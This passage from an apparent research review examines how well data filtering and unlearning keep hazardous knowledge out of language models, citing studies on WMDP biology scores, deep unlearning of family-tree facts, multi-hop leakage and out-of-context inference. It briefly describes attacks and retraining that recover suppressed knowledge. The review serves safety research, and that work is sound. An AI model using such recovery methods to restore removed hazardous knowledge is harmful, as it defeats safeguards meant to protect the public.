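With the books' sinks off, the model predicted the books' text and answered 200 fill-in-the-blank questions about as well as the comparison model did. Given the first words of the series, which introduce Mr and Mrs Dursley, it continued with a meeting of a city council. With the sinks on, its continuation was garbled but mentioned Hogwarts and Madame Maxime. With the sinks off, prompts optimised to extract the text worked no better than they did on the comparison model. When the researchers trained both models on part of the books,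 they learned at about the same rate. An ordinary model that had unlearned the books recovered within ten training steps.

This is strong evidence that the model matches its baseline, but the baseline may know a fair amount about Harry Potter. The test removes the books, but the baseline still trained on pages from the open web, which presumably include reviews and fan sites.

In all these tests, the removal is also a form of gating, since the sinks stay in the model. Ghosal and colleagues mention that a developer could remove a source for good by setting its sink neurons to zero, but this would be awkward in the Wikipedia model, where each sink neuron serves about 75,000 articles. Erasing only 55 articles would zero about half of the sink neurons.

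### Requests that match no source

A developer has to define the sources before training. Ghosal and colleagues tested only removal requests that matched those definitions exactly, and they call other requests an open problem. If the sources are articles, the developer can switch off the article on Napoleon. That would not satisfy a request to remove everything about him, because hundreds of articles mention him and the facts they share are in the backbone, which has no switch.

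A NULL is designed to keep facts that several sources share, which is a serious obstacle to using article-level sources for hazardous knowledge. If three papers state a dangerous fact, the NULL is designed to keep it. Treating the whole subject as one source, as with the Harry Potter books, would avoid this problem, but the developer would then have to assign every relevant document to that source correctly. The backbone could still learn the subject's facts from any documents placed in other clusters.

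Users' questions don't always match a source either. The system compares each prompt with all the sources and turns on the sinks of the closest one. It can't yet combine sources when a question needs more than one. The tests also cover only models of 1 billion parameters, and no one has shown that the separation would last through the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

### Training without dual-use biology

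Data filtering is the practical way to make a model that never saw the material. The filtered model's scores directly measure how much can be learned from the remaining documents. In the most thorough public experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute filtered out documents related to biological threats.

Their filter has two stages:

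1. A program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms that another language model had extracted from expert-selected papers. A document with fewer than two of the terms stays in the training data. This clears more than 90% of documents very cheaply.
2. A classifier, which is a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, reads the other documents and decides which to remove.

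Training also had two stages, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the term search caught, which was 8.4% of documents in the first stage and 9.4% in the second. The weak filter did the same in the first stage but used the classifier in the second, where it removed 5.0%. Every version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

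The scores on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing gives 25%, were:

| Training data | All questions | Questions that resist guessing | Each answer scored separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

Filtering worked, and it did not noticeably harm the models' general ability. To check whether the filtered models were just unused to multiple-choice questions, O'Brien and colleagues gave one filtered and one unfiltered model extra practice with the format. Both improved by about two points, so the gap remained.

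How much biology the filtered models appear to know depends on how they are tested. When a model has no options to compare, it scores close to chance, as if it knew nothing about the material. When it has four options, it scores about 34%, even on questions that other models could not guess from the options alone. Some of the difference is probably test-taking skill. But a model that knows ordinary biology can also make a simple inference, ruling out an option that makes no biological sense, and the filter tries to keep that general knowledge.

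### How well the ignorance lasts

The filtered models were much harder to retrain than models that had learned the material and then had it suppressed. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not increase their knowledge of the material, but it quickly undid the scrambling produced by circuit breaking.

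O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 training steps is not very many, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to get. The WMDP team reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, which contain only stand-ins for dangerous material. It is unknown how much effort it would take to assemble a collection of actual dangerous material, or how well a model would learn from it.

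Models trained without the material could still answer questions about it when it was included in the prompt. The researchers tested this with 1,000 new questions, written with a language model's help from the abstracts of scientific papers. The result fits the limiting argument, because filtering removes facts from the training data but leaves the model able to read a biology paper.

### Attempts to go lower

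O'Brien and colleagues also tried two ways of making a model perform worse on the material than one that had never seen it, one of which was adding circuit breaking to the filtered models. These models failed to answer the new questions correctly even with the abstract in the prompt, which filtering alone cannot achieve. But the extra protection failed when the researchers combined further training with text in the prompt.

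They also tried to teach the models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the papers with subtle errors in one version and absurd ones in another, then mixed these papers into the training data. A model that believes false answers should score lower than one that doesn't know the answers. But the false papers gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the score. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the papers made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them exploit weaknesses in the multiple-choice questions. They also doubt that papers rewritten separately could produce consistent false beliefs. Neither attempt reliably lowered scores below the baseline.

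### Anthropic's experiment

Companies that train the largest models also filter their data, but they publish little about it. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that these companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training. In documentation for its open-weight model, quoted in the same article, OpenAI says it filtered out hazardous biosecurity knowledge before training.

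Anthropic has published more than most. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an attempt to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six kinds of classifier by their F1 scores:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. The best classifier, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.96 but was too expensive to run on all the training data, so the researchers used a much smaller model trained for the task, which scored 0.94.

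They then trained a pair of models from scratch, one with the filter and one without. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction because they count from the 25% that guessing gives:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Anthropic's filter removed a third of the model's lead over guessing, while scores for general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, code and prose did not fall significantly. By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed about 46% of the lead on all biology questions. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the subjects and models differ and Anthropic's unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to lose.

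Anthropic's researchers also tried having Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the documents flagged by the small classifier. Claude had the best F1 score, but the filtering failed: the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the harmful questions than the unfiltered model. The researchers had no labelled real documents, so they had measured F1 on synthetic ones, and they suspect that real training documents are too different from these. A high classifier score is therefore weak evidence that the model won't learn the subject. The researchers did not test how much of the knowledge would return with further training or with text in the prompt.

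### Filtering words instead of documents

If a long history of Corsica contains one sentence on Napoleon's birthplace, a filter that works on whole documents must either discard the whole history or let the birthplace through. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, avoided this problem by filtering individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a closely related subject.

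The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can be about medicine or computer security. The researchers tested two ways of handling the tokens it flags. With loss masking, the model reads the token but is not trained to predict it, as with the looked-up values in an LMLM. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the compute slowdown, which is similar to the inverse of GRAM's compute ratio. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one-thirtieth of the compute. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. The second figure is probably rough, because 1/7,000 of the compute is less than even their smallest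 model should have needed. Token filtering also did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology than document filtering that was equally effective against medicine.

The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Their answers to ordinary health questions were usually wrong and sometimes nonsense, such as one that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. They were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, but they could still recognise medical text almost as reliably as an unfiltered model, which made them easy to control. After the same refusal training, the model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it refused hardly any other questions.

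Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. The model trained with token removal needed the most, 13 times as much as a model that had gone through the unlearning method RMU. A model trained with loss masking needed only 3 times as much as the RMU model. Masking therefore kept out much less than removal did, presumably because a model learns something about a word from reading it in context, even if it is never trained to predict that word. This is another reason to doubt that an LMLM's weights contain none of the facts in its database.

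### What the filter misses

O'Brien and colleagues' term search catches 98% of the relevant documents in their test set, but the remaining 2% could still be many documents in the full training data. The first stage alone contained about 410 million documents. If 1% of those were relevant, a search that missed 2% of them would leave in about 82,000. The test set also consists mostly of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, so the search may miss more in other kinds of text.

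A model can learn a lot from a small amount of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English documents, some of which quoted an occasional French sentence. A filter for French documents would not have removed those pages.

Rathi and Radford reversed some of their classifier's decisions at random to see how much mistakes matter. When the classifier was nearly right, a few extra errors made filtering much less effective, but further errors mattered less and less. A developer can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious, if the model is large enough to learn the wanted subjects from the remaining data. But in Rathi and Radford's tests, this also made the models somewhat worse at everything.

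Like Roland and colleagues, Rathi and Radford found that filtering had more effect on larger models. But they warn that this trend could reverse if a sufficiently capable model can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter missed. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, which is far too small to settle the question.

They also point out that better labels would not prevent one kind of miss. Their classifier looks for text about medicine, but the goal is to remove any text that makes the model better at medicine. Some of that text may be about something else, as with the airport in Ajaccio, and even a perfect classifier will leave it in.

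A filtered model is therefore an exact baseline only for the documents or tokens that the filter removed. For the subject as a whole, it probably overestimates what a model would know without seeing any of the material, because it was trained on everything the filter missed. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models score 34% on a test where guessing would give 25%. The extra nine points could come from missed documents, inference or skill at multiple-choice tests, and we can't tell which from the score alone. A better filter would reduce only the contribution from missed documents.

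## Can a removed fact be deduced from the facts that remain?

The simplest kind of inference is deduction, in which a fact follows from others by a rule that someone can write down. For example, Napoleon's birthplace follows from where his mother was on the day he was born. To stop a model from deducing a removed fact, a developer has to remove some of the remaining facts too. In a small family tree, the developer can work out exactly which ones, though current methods badly damage other knowledge when removing them. In science, it is much harder to know what to remove.

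### Deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, gave this stricter goal its name and its definition. They write each fact as a triple, so that (Cal, mother, Ana) means that Cal's mother is Ana. A rule has the form

B₁ ∧ B₂ ∧ … ∧ Bₙ → A

which means that A is true whenever all the B facts are true. Let K be the set of facts a model knows and R a set of rules. The deductive closure, Ω(K, R), is everything that follows from K by the rules, including K itself. To find it, apply every rule to the known facts, add the results to the list, and repeat until nothing new appears.

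Suppose an unlearning method tries to remove a target fact k and in doing so removes a set of facts U. It has deeply unlearned k if

k ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R)

The removed fact k must not follow from the facts that remain. Unlearning is superficial if k is gone but can still be deduced from those facts using the rules.

A method could satisfy this definition by deleting everything the model knows, so Wu and colleagues also define minimal deep unlearning. A set of facts U is minimal if k can no longer be deduced once all of U is removed, but can still be deduced if only part of U is removed. A fact can have many minimal sets.

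This standard is stricter than matching the retrained baseline. If a model that never saw the source can deduce the fact, unlearning that matches the baseline perfectly is still superficial. The definition also does not depend on whether the model can reason, because Wu and colleagues are concerned about someone who asks the model for the remaining facts one at a time and combines them on paper.

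### A worked example

Suppose a model knows five facts:

- Ana is Cal's mother.
- Ben is Ana's husband.
- Ben is Cal's father.
- Dee is Cal's full sister.
- Ana is Dee's mother.

The developer deletes "Ana is Cal's mother". Two rules bring it back:

- **Marriage rule:** (X, father, Z) ∧ (Y, husband, Z) → (X, mother, Y)
- **Sister rule:** (X, full sister, Z) ∧ (Z, mother, Y) → (X, mother, Y)

The marriage rule can give a false answer, for example if Ana is Cal's stepmother. The sister rule is more reliable because full sisters have the same two parents by definition. It would fail only if the records used "mother" loosely, for instance for a woman who had adopted Dee but not Cal. If the records said only "sister", the rule could also fail for half-sisters.

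These two routes to the deleted fact share no premises, so the developer has to delete one premise from each to block both. In general, blocking k routes with no shared premises takes at least k further deletions.

The rules can also restore a deleted premise, so choosing what to delete may need more care. Suppose the model also stores the fact that Ben is Dee's father, and the developer deletes "Ben is Cal's father" and "Ana is Dee's mother". The marriage rule restores "Ana is Dee's mother", and the sister rule then restores the target. Deleting "Ben is Ana's husband" and "Ana is Dee's mother" instead would have worked, because nothing would then connect Ana to the family. But the model would also lose the fact of whom Ana married, which didn't need to be hidden.

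Routes that rarely work can still add up. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there are twenty independent routes to a fact, each of which gives the right answer 5% of the time. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. To get this down to 5%, the developer would have to block 19 of the routes, or make each of them work only about 0.26% of the time. The assumption of independence matters a lot here. Routes that share a premise tend to fail together, and if all twenty always succeeded or failed together the chance would be just 5%. Someone who tried all twenty would also need a way to tell which answer was right.

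### Removing one fact from an invented family

To test existing unlearning methods, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people spanning four generations. The dataset has 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs) and 48 rules about families. They considered using real facts, but the public databases were too incomplete. Some listed country A as a neighbour of country B without listing B as a neighbour of A.

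The researchers fine-tuned four models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on the invented facts. They then used four unlearning methods to remove 55 family relationships, one at a time. Gradient ascent trains the model to get the target fact wrong, and NPO is a gentler version of it. Task vector trains a copy of the model on the target fact until it overfits, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Who's Harry Potter uses a similar copy to adjust the model's output probabilities.

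The main measure is recall, which compares the removed facts U with whichever minimal set U\* they cover best:

recall = max |U ∩ U\*| / |U\*|

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model still knows. Finding the best minimal set exactly can take too long, so the researchers randomly generated a varied collection of sets. More than half of the facts had between 6 and 17 sets in this collection, and removing one fact could require removing more than ten facts.

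The following table shows accuracy once recall had reached at least 0.8:

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

Even in the best case, removing one fact also removed 23% of the facts the model should have kept. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much loss of accuracy, so most of the damage came from trying to block the ways it could be deduced from other facts. The damage was mainly to closely related knowledge. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, accuracy stayed above 0.8 for biographical facts but was only about 0.6 for family relationships.

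These results are worse than they look, because only a recall of 1 counts as deep unlearning. At a recall of 0.8, a method has removed only part of every minimal set, so by definition the target still follows from the facts that remain. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version of the benchmark, Eval-DU, that adds a separate success score to recall and accuracy.

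The rules also oversimplify real families. One treats a man's child as his wife's child, which ignores stepmothers. Two others, as printed, make a son-in-law or daughter-in-law a child, which is probably a misprint. This matters little for invented families, but a developer who used such rules on real records would delete facts that don't help prove the removed one.

### Questions that depend on the removed fact

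Another test of unlearning is to ask multi-hop questions, which require several facts. Qian and colleagues give the example of asking on which continent a man called Louis Joseph held citizenship. The model has to recall that he was a citizen of France and that France is in Europe. If it still answers "Europe" after supposedly forgetting his citizenship, it may have kept the fact and only stopped stating it.

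Unlike in the Ana and Cal case, where the model deduces the removed fact from other facts, the removed fact here is a premise, and the question is whether the model can still use it. Multi-hop leakage of this kind is mainly evidence of suppression, because a model that had really lost the citizenship could get the continent right only by guessing or by some other route.

Qian and colleagues wrote questions with six logical forms, based on facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. They tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and measured

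forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

A score of 100% means the model no longer gets any of the questions right. A negative score means it gets more right than before. The table gives the scores of three methods on Llama-3.1-8B, with invented examples in which the removed fact is Napoleon's birthplace. Attention shifting, the last of the three, reduces the model's attention to key words in the unwanted material.

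| Form | Invented example | Gradient ascent | Task vector | Attention shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Where was Napoleon born? | 72.0% | 59.0% | 5.8% |
| Chain | On which island was Napoleon born? | 82.8% | 63.5% | −16.3% |
| Other name | Where was the victor of Austerlitz born? | 69.1% | 39.8% | 61.5% |
| Shared property | What do Napoleon and the singer Tino Rossi have in common? | 74.7% | 69.4% | 72.5% |
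| General rule | If museums admit natives of their town free, where would Napoleon get in free? | 76.7% | 52.7% | −54.8% |
| Elimination | If Napoleon was not born in Bastia or Corte, where was he born? | 33.3% | 34.9% | 71.0% |
| Reasoning backwards | All natives of Napoleon's home town are Corsican, and Marie is not. Where was she not born? | 88.6% | 27.6% | −43.9% |

Earlier multi-hop benchmarks mostly used questions that link facts in a chain. The task vector method scored 63.5% on these but only 27.6% on questions that required reasoning backwards, so those benchmarks would have made it look much better than it is. The weak points also varied between methods and models, so passing one kind of question is a poor guide to performance on the others.

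However, not all of the remaining accuracy is leakage. A model that had never learned Napoleon's birthplace might get the elimination question right by naming the best-known Corsican town not yet ruled out. The score compares each model only with itself before the removal, so it can't separate such answers from retained knowledge. A model retrained without the fact would be a better comparison.

Stronger forgetting also did more damage. With Llama on the Wikidata questions, a method called PALU reached an overall forget quality of 93.0%, but the model kept only half its performance on a set of reasoning tasks. RMU kept 99.2% of that performance but removed little. Qian and colleagues also tried three existing attacks on the unlearned models, and in the worst case the model again answered 96% of the direct questions it had apparently forgotten.

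*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) reports a more promising result on Wikidata questions of up to three hops. Its method, NEDS, trains a model to forget the target fact while also training it on related facts that it should keep. On Llama-3-8B, NEDS scored 1.000 for forgetting on both direct and multi-hop questions, compared with 0.635 and 0.406 for NPO. The score on facts that the model should keep fell only slightly under NEDS, from 0.728 to 0.698. NPO unexpectedly raised that score to 0.938, which makes the score hard to interpret. NEDS also scored only 0.725 for forgetting on reversed questions, which give the answer and ask for the subject, so the model had probably not lost the link entirely.

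### Finding the routes and cutting them

None of these methods looks for the facts from which a model could deduce the target. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, do this explicitly with a method called DUMIC. Their example is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from the fact that Arthur is the father of both. DUMIC has three stages:

1. **Search.** A program asks the model for facts about Ron, then for facts about the people it mentions, and so on until it reaches Ginny. It also reads the model's internal states for names that the model did not mention.
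2. **Prune.** Another language model checks whether the facts on each route really support the target. The program also discards facts that the model doesn't confidently know.
3. **Cut.** The program picks the cheapest set of facts C that breaks every route it found, where the cost of a fact t is the model's confidence in it, u(t):

C\* = argmin Σ u(t), summed over the facts t in C

An ordinary unlearning method then removes the target and the facts in C\*. The third stage is a minimum cut, a standard problem that computers can solve quickly. It is easier than the general problem that Wu and colleagues faced because DUMIC considers only routes that form a chain from one name to another.

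Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B with relationships from the Harry Potter books. They chose the 100 facts with the most supporting routes. For each route, the score is 1 if the model now gets any of its facts wrong, and otherwise depends on how far the model's confidence in the weakest fact has fallen. They also checked how many answers about 30 nearby facts stayed the same. These are the results for a version of NPO that also trains on material to keep:

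| Facts to remove | Qwen: routes blocked | Qwen: nearby facts kept | Gemma: routes blocked | Gemma: nearby facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Target and everything on the routes | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

With the most favourable of the five unlearning methods, the minimum cut on Qwen blocked nearly as much as removing everything and kept far more nearby knowledge. With gradient ascent, it kept 74.5% of nearby answers, hardly more than the 70.7% kept after removing everything. On Gemma, removing everything with gradient ascent reduced the model's scores on nearby facts and reasoning to zero. The minimum cut avoided this but left many ways to deduce the removed facts.

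The score is an average over routes, but one open route is enough to deduce the target. Qwen had about 32 known routes per target, so an average of 0.883 could leave three or four of them open. The number of targets with no open routes would be more useful.

The search also misses some valid routes. It found at least one valid route for 96% of the targets on Qwen and 93% on Gemma. But on Gemma it found 1,376 valid routes in total, while a search of a map of relationships built from the books found 2,794. The minimum cut is not guaranteed to block routes that the search missed.

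Results get worse as the list of targets grows. On Qwen, the average score across the five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have found fewer of the routes to the additional targets. A real list of hazardous facts could easily contain more than 200.

With an external memory, a developer could delete the entries for the facts chosen for removal, along with any paraphrases, instead of relying on unlearning. This would make the removal more reliable, but it would not help the developer find the routes by which a removed fact could be deduced from those that remain.

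### If a premise changes, does the conclusion change?

Removing premises blocks a conclusion only if the model uses them to reach it. The model may have learned the conclusion separately, in which case removing the premises changes nothing. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (Niu, 2026) studied this in small transformers by editing a premise and checking whether the conclusion changed accordingly.

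Suppose someone edits a model so that Cal's mother is Eva instead of Ana. If the edit propagates, the answer to "Who is the husband of Cal's mother?" should change from Ben to Eva's husband. Niu trained models on about 40,000 invented facts of this kind and on questions that combined two of them. The models had four designs: an ordinary transformer, a looped one that runs the same few layers four times, and a version of each with an added memory. The memory was a bank of 128 small MLPs that the model used several times while answering.

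Niu counted only edits that had succeeded on the direct question, and only combined questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Across five training runs of each design, the share of combined answers that changed as they should was:

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.00–0.03 | 0.71–0.96 |
| Looped transformer | 0.04–0.30 | 0.78–0.92 |

The memory made the difference. Niu found that the looped model with memory looked up the first fact, then used the result to look up the second. It read each fact from the same place as when answering a direct question, so an edit there affected both kinds of answer. The ordinary transformer had probably memorised the combined answers as separate facts, since it could not answer new combinations.

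Separable memory has an advantage for blocking knowledge, because if a model looks up its premises each time, removing one should also remove the conclusions that rest on it. In an ordinary network, the developer also has to check for stored copies of the conclusions. However, Niu edited facts rather than deleting them, and does not claim that the result applies to large language models or to systems that search a database of documents.

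The separation was also incomplete. With the memory switched off, the looped model still recalled 33% of the single facts, so its other weights stored a good deal of knowledge.

Niu then damaged the memory of the looped model by deleting parameters at random:

| Memory parameters deleted | Single facts recalled | New combinations answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 80.7% |
| 25% | 99.7% | 52.4% |
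| 50% | 79.1% | 2.0% |
| 75% | 11.6% | 0.1% |

With a quarter of its parameters gone, the model recalled almost every fact but had lost about a third of its ability to combine them. Occasional failures of recall cannot explain this, because if each lookup works 99.7% of the time, two in a row should work 99.4% of the time.

A more likely explanation is that combining facts requires more precise lookups. The model answers a direct question correctly as long as the right answer ranks above the others. In a combined question, it uses its internal result from the first lookup to find the second fact. Damage could make that result less precise without changing which answer ranks highest, and the imprecise result could then lead to the wrong second fact. The model had also seen the single facts word for word in training but had never seen these combinations.

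Failing a multi-hop test is therefore weak evidence of deep unlearning. The damaged model could no longer answer many of the combined questions, but a user could still ask it for each premise and deduce the answer themselves. Testing each premise separately, as Wang and colleagues do, is a more reliable check.

### From family trees to science

All this evidence comes from invented facts, public facts about people and places, and novels. Hazardous knowledge is mostly scientific, and scientific rules are often less certain than rules about family relationships.

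Gallium is a harmless example from chemistry. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used an undiscovered element's neighbours in the periodic table to predict that its density would be about 6 grams per cubic centimetre. Chemists discovered the element, gallium, four years later, and its density is 5.9. Deleting this figure from a model would not stop anyone from estimating it the same way. But the same reasoning fails for gallium's melting point. Aluminium, above it in the table, melts at 660 °C and indium, below it, at 157 °C, so gallium might be expected to melt at around 400 °C, but it melts at 30 °C.

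The deductive closure cannot handle a rule like this well. If the developer includes the rule in R, the closure contains a false melting point. If the developer leaves it out, the density counts as safely removed even though a chemist could estimate it in a minute. Dahal and colleagues ran into a milder form of this problem with ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge such as what objects are used for. Its relations often have several right answers, which made multi-hop questions unreliable, so they reported their main multi-hop results on Wikidata alone.

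Confidence scores are a partial solution. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that apparently forgotten facts may persist through correlated information. They measure this using a network of related facts with a confidence score for each. DUMIC similarly rates a whole chain of facts by its least certain one. But these scores measure how sure the model is of the facts, not how reliably the conclusion follows from them. Three steps that each hold 80% of the time lead to the right answer only about half the time, even if the model is certain of every premise.

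The routes to a removed fact are also harder to find in science than in novels. Wang and colleagues could check their search against a map built from the novels, which contain everything there is to know about the characters. No such text exists for a branch of science. A scientific inference may also combine several measurements with a general law, rather than form a chain of named things that a program can follow. Even a perfect method of cutting routes is of limited use to a developer who doesn't know what they are.

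The premises are also more valuable, because a general law supports thousands of harmless conclusions, while few people need to know who Ana's husband is. DUMIC's cost formula ignores this difference. It sets a fact's cost equal to the model's confidence in it, so no fact has a cost above 1, however useful it is. If removing one basic law would block the same routes as removing two obscure measurements, each with a confidence of 0.9, the program would remove the law. A better formula would count what else depends on each fact, but the program might then find no low-cost set of facts to remove. The developer would have to choose between leaving the target deducible and removing much of the surrounding subject.

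## Can a model work out a fact that no document states?

When a missing fact follows logically from other facts, a developer can at least look for those facts. Training data can also contain thousands of weak hints that never mention the missing fact and prove nothing individually. In experiments on older models, training on such hints sometimes taught a model the missing fact, but unreliably. Current models can also reason in writing, and one has proved theorems that no known document contained. Reasoning helps much less with facts that someone has to measure.

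### Five cities without names

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, asked whether a model could infer a censored fact from hints scattered through its training data. They call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is inductive because the model has to combine many observations, and out-of-context because it sees them only in training, with none in the prompt. In their notation, a hidden value z determines both the training documents D and the test questions Q:

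D ~ φ_T(z), Q ~ φ_E(z)

The questions look nothing like the training documents, so a model trained on those documents can do well on the questions only if it has learned the unstated fact.

In the researchers' best-known test, the hidden values were the identities of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos), each given a code, such as City 50337 for Paris. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on 25,225 statements giving the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known one. For example, one statement put City 50337 at 11,800 km from Santiago, and another put it north of Kinshasa. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so no statement identified a coded city by naming a close neighbour. The researchers also shifted each distance at random by up to 200 km to stop the model from matching it to a figure it had memorised.

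A person could solve this with a globe. The city's distance from Santiago places it on a circle around Santiago. Its distance from Sydney gives a second circle that crosses the first at two points, and a third distance usually shows which point is right. The random shifts widen the circles into bands, but with enough statements the area where they overlap is still small. GPT-3.5 had no globe and wrote out no intermediate steps. It was trained on the statements in a single pass, which adjusted its weights to predict them better.

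Afterwards, the model named the right city 56% of the time when the researchers asked what a code stood for. They also asked which of five foods people commonly eat in the coded city, taking the wrong options from neighbouring countries. The model gave the right food a 57% probability, compared with 20% for guessing. None of the statements mentioned food, so the model had to combine the city's identity with what it already knew about the country.

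A model might answer "Paris" because Paris is famous. To control for this, the researchers measured how often the model gave each city's name regardless of which code they asked about. Averaged over the five cities, this control cannot exceed 20%, because the five names together make up at most 100% of the answers to any question. For multiple-choice questions, they used GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning as the control. The fine-tuned models consistently beat both controls.

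The researchers also put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, without letting it write out any steps. The model did no better than the controls. From this, the researchers concluded that the fine-tuned models had probably inferred the cities during training, rather than recalling the statements and working out the answer when asked.

The test was easier in one important way than inferring a fact censored from ordinary training data. In training and testing, the prompt included the fact that each code stood for a real city, and all the training statements were about those codes. In ordinary data, the hints would be mixed in with millions of unrelated documents, with no indication that there was something to find.

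### Where the inference fails

Treutlein and colleagues tested four other kinds of hidden value. GPT-3.5 did better than the controls on all four, but its answers were often poor:

| Training data | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single coin flips | How biased each coin was | Could tell which way a coin was biased, but not whether it was biased or fair |
| Inputs and outputs of 19 functions | The definition of each function | Defined most of the simple ones, but struggled with more complex ones |
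| Inputs and outputs of two unnamed functions | Which two functions they were | Better than the control, but poor |
| Odd-or-even sums of hidden 0s and 1s | The value of each hidden variable | 80% probability on the right value (guessing gives 50%) |

The coin test shows how information can enter a model's weights without producing a useful answer. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. Every fine-tuned model preferred the answer 80%, even those trained on the 70% coin, so asking one of them would not have told a user which coin it was trained on. But the models trained on the 80% coin preferred that answer more strongly, and the researchers could use this difference to sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly.

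The city test also worked only for famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after the researchers added distances to nearby places in Turkey. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city, so the researchers chose five very large cities. A hazardous detail is more likely to resemble Ankara than Istanbul, because it is usually obscure and often similar to something better known.

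GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. On three of these it was no better at predicting the training data, so its advantage there wasn't just a closer fit to that data. This suggests the ability grows with scale, though the two models may differ in design and fine-tuning as well as size.

These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and Treutlein and colleagues thought at the time that such models were unlikely to show this ability in situations that matter for safety. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the city test on a 2026 model. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) is the closest recent work, but it tests whether training a model to favour certain teams affects its politics. We therefore don't know how much better current models are at inferring a hidden fact this way.

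### Why two facts can be harder than thousands

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, reached a much more negative conclusion with a simpler test. They invented people with names like ReverentDawn, gave them birth years between 1991 and 2010, and fine-tuned models on facts about them until the models recalled over 90% of the facts. They then asked questions that required two of these facts. The main model was LLaMA2-13B-Chat, an open model with 13 billion parameters:

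| Facts in the training data | Question | Guessing | Fine-tuned on the facts | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The birth years of Y and Z | Were Y and Z born in the same year? | 50% | 50.8% | 100% |
| X's birth year; X and Y were born in the same year | When was Y born? | 5% | 5.0% | 100% |
| X and Y were born in the same year, and so were X and Z | Were Y and Z born in the same year? | 50% | 50.5% | 89.3% |

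The model could do the reasoning when the facts were in its prompt, but not when they appeared only in its training data. Putting both facts side by side in the same training text barely helped. Four other models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, gave similar results.

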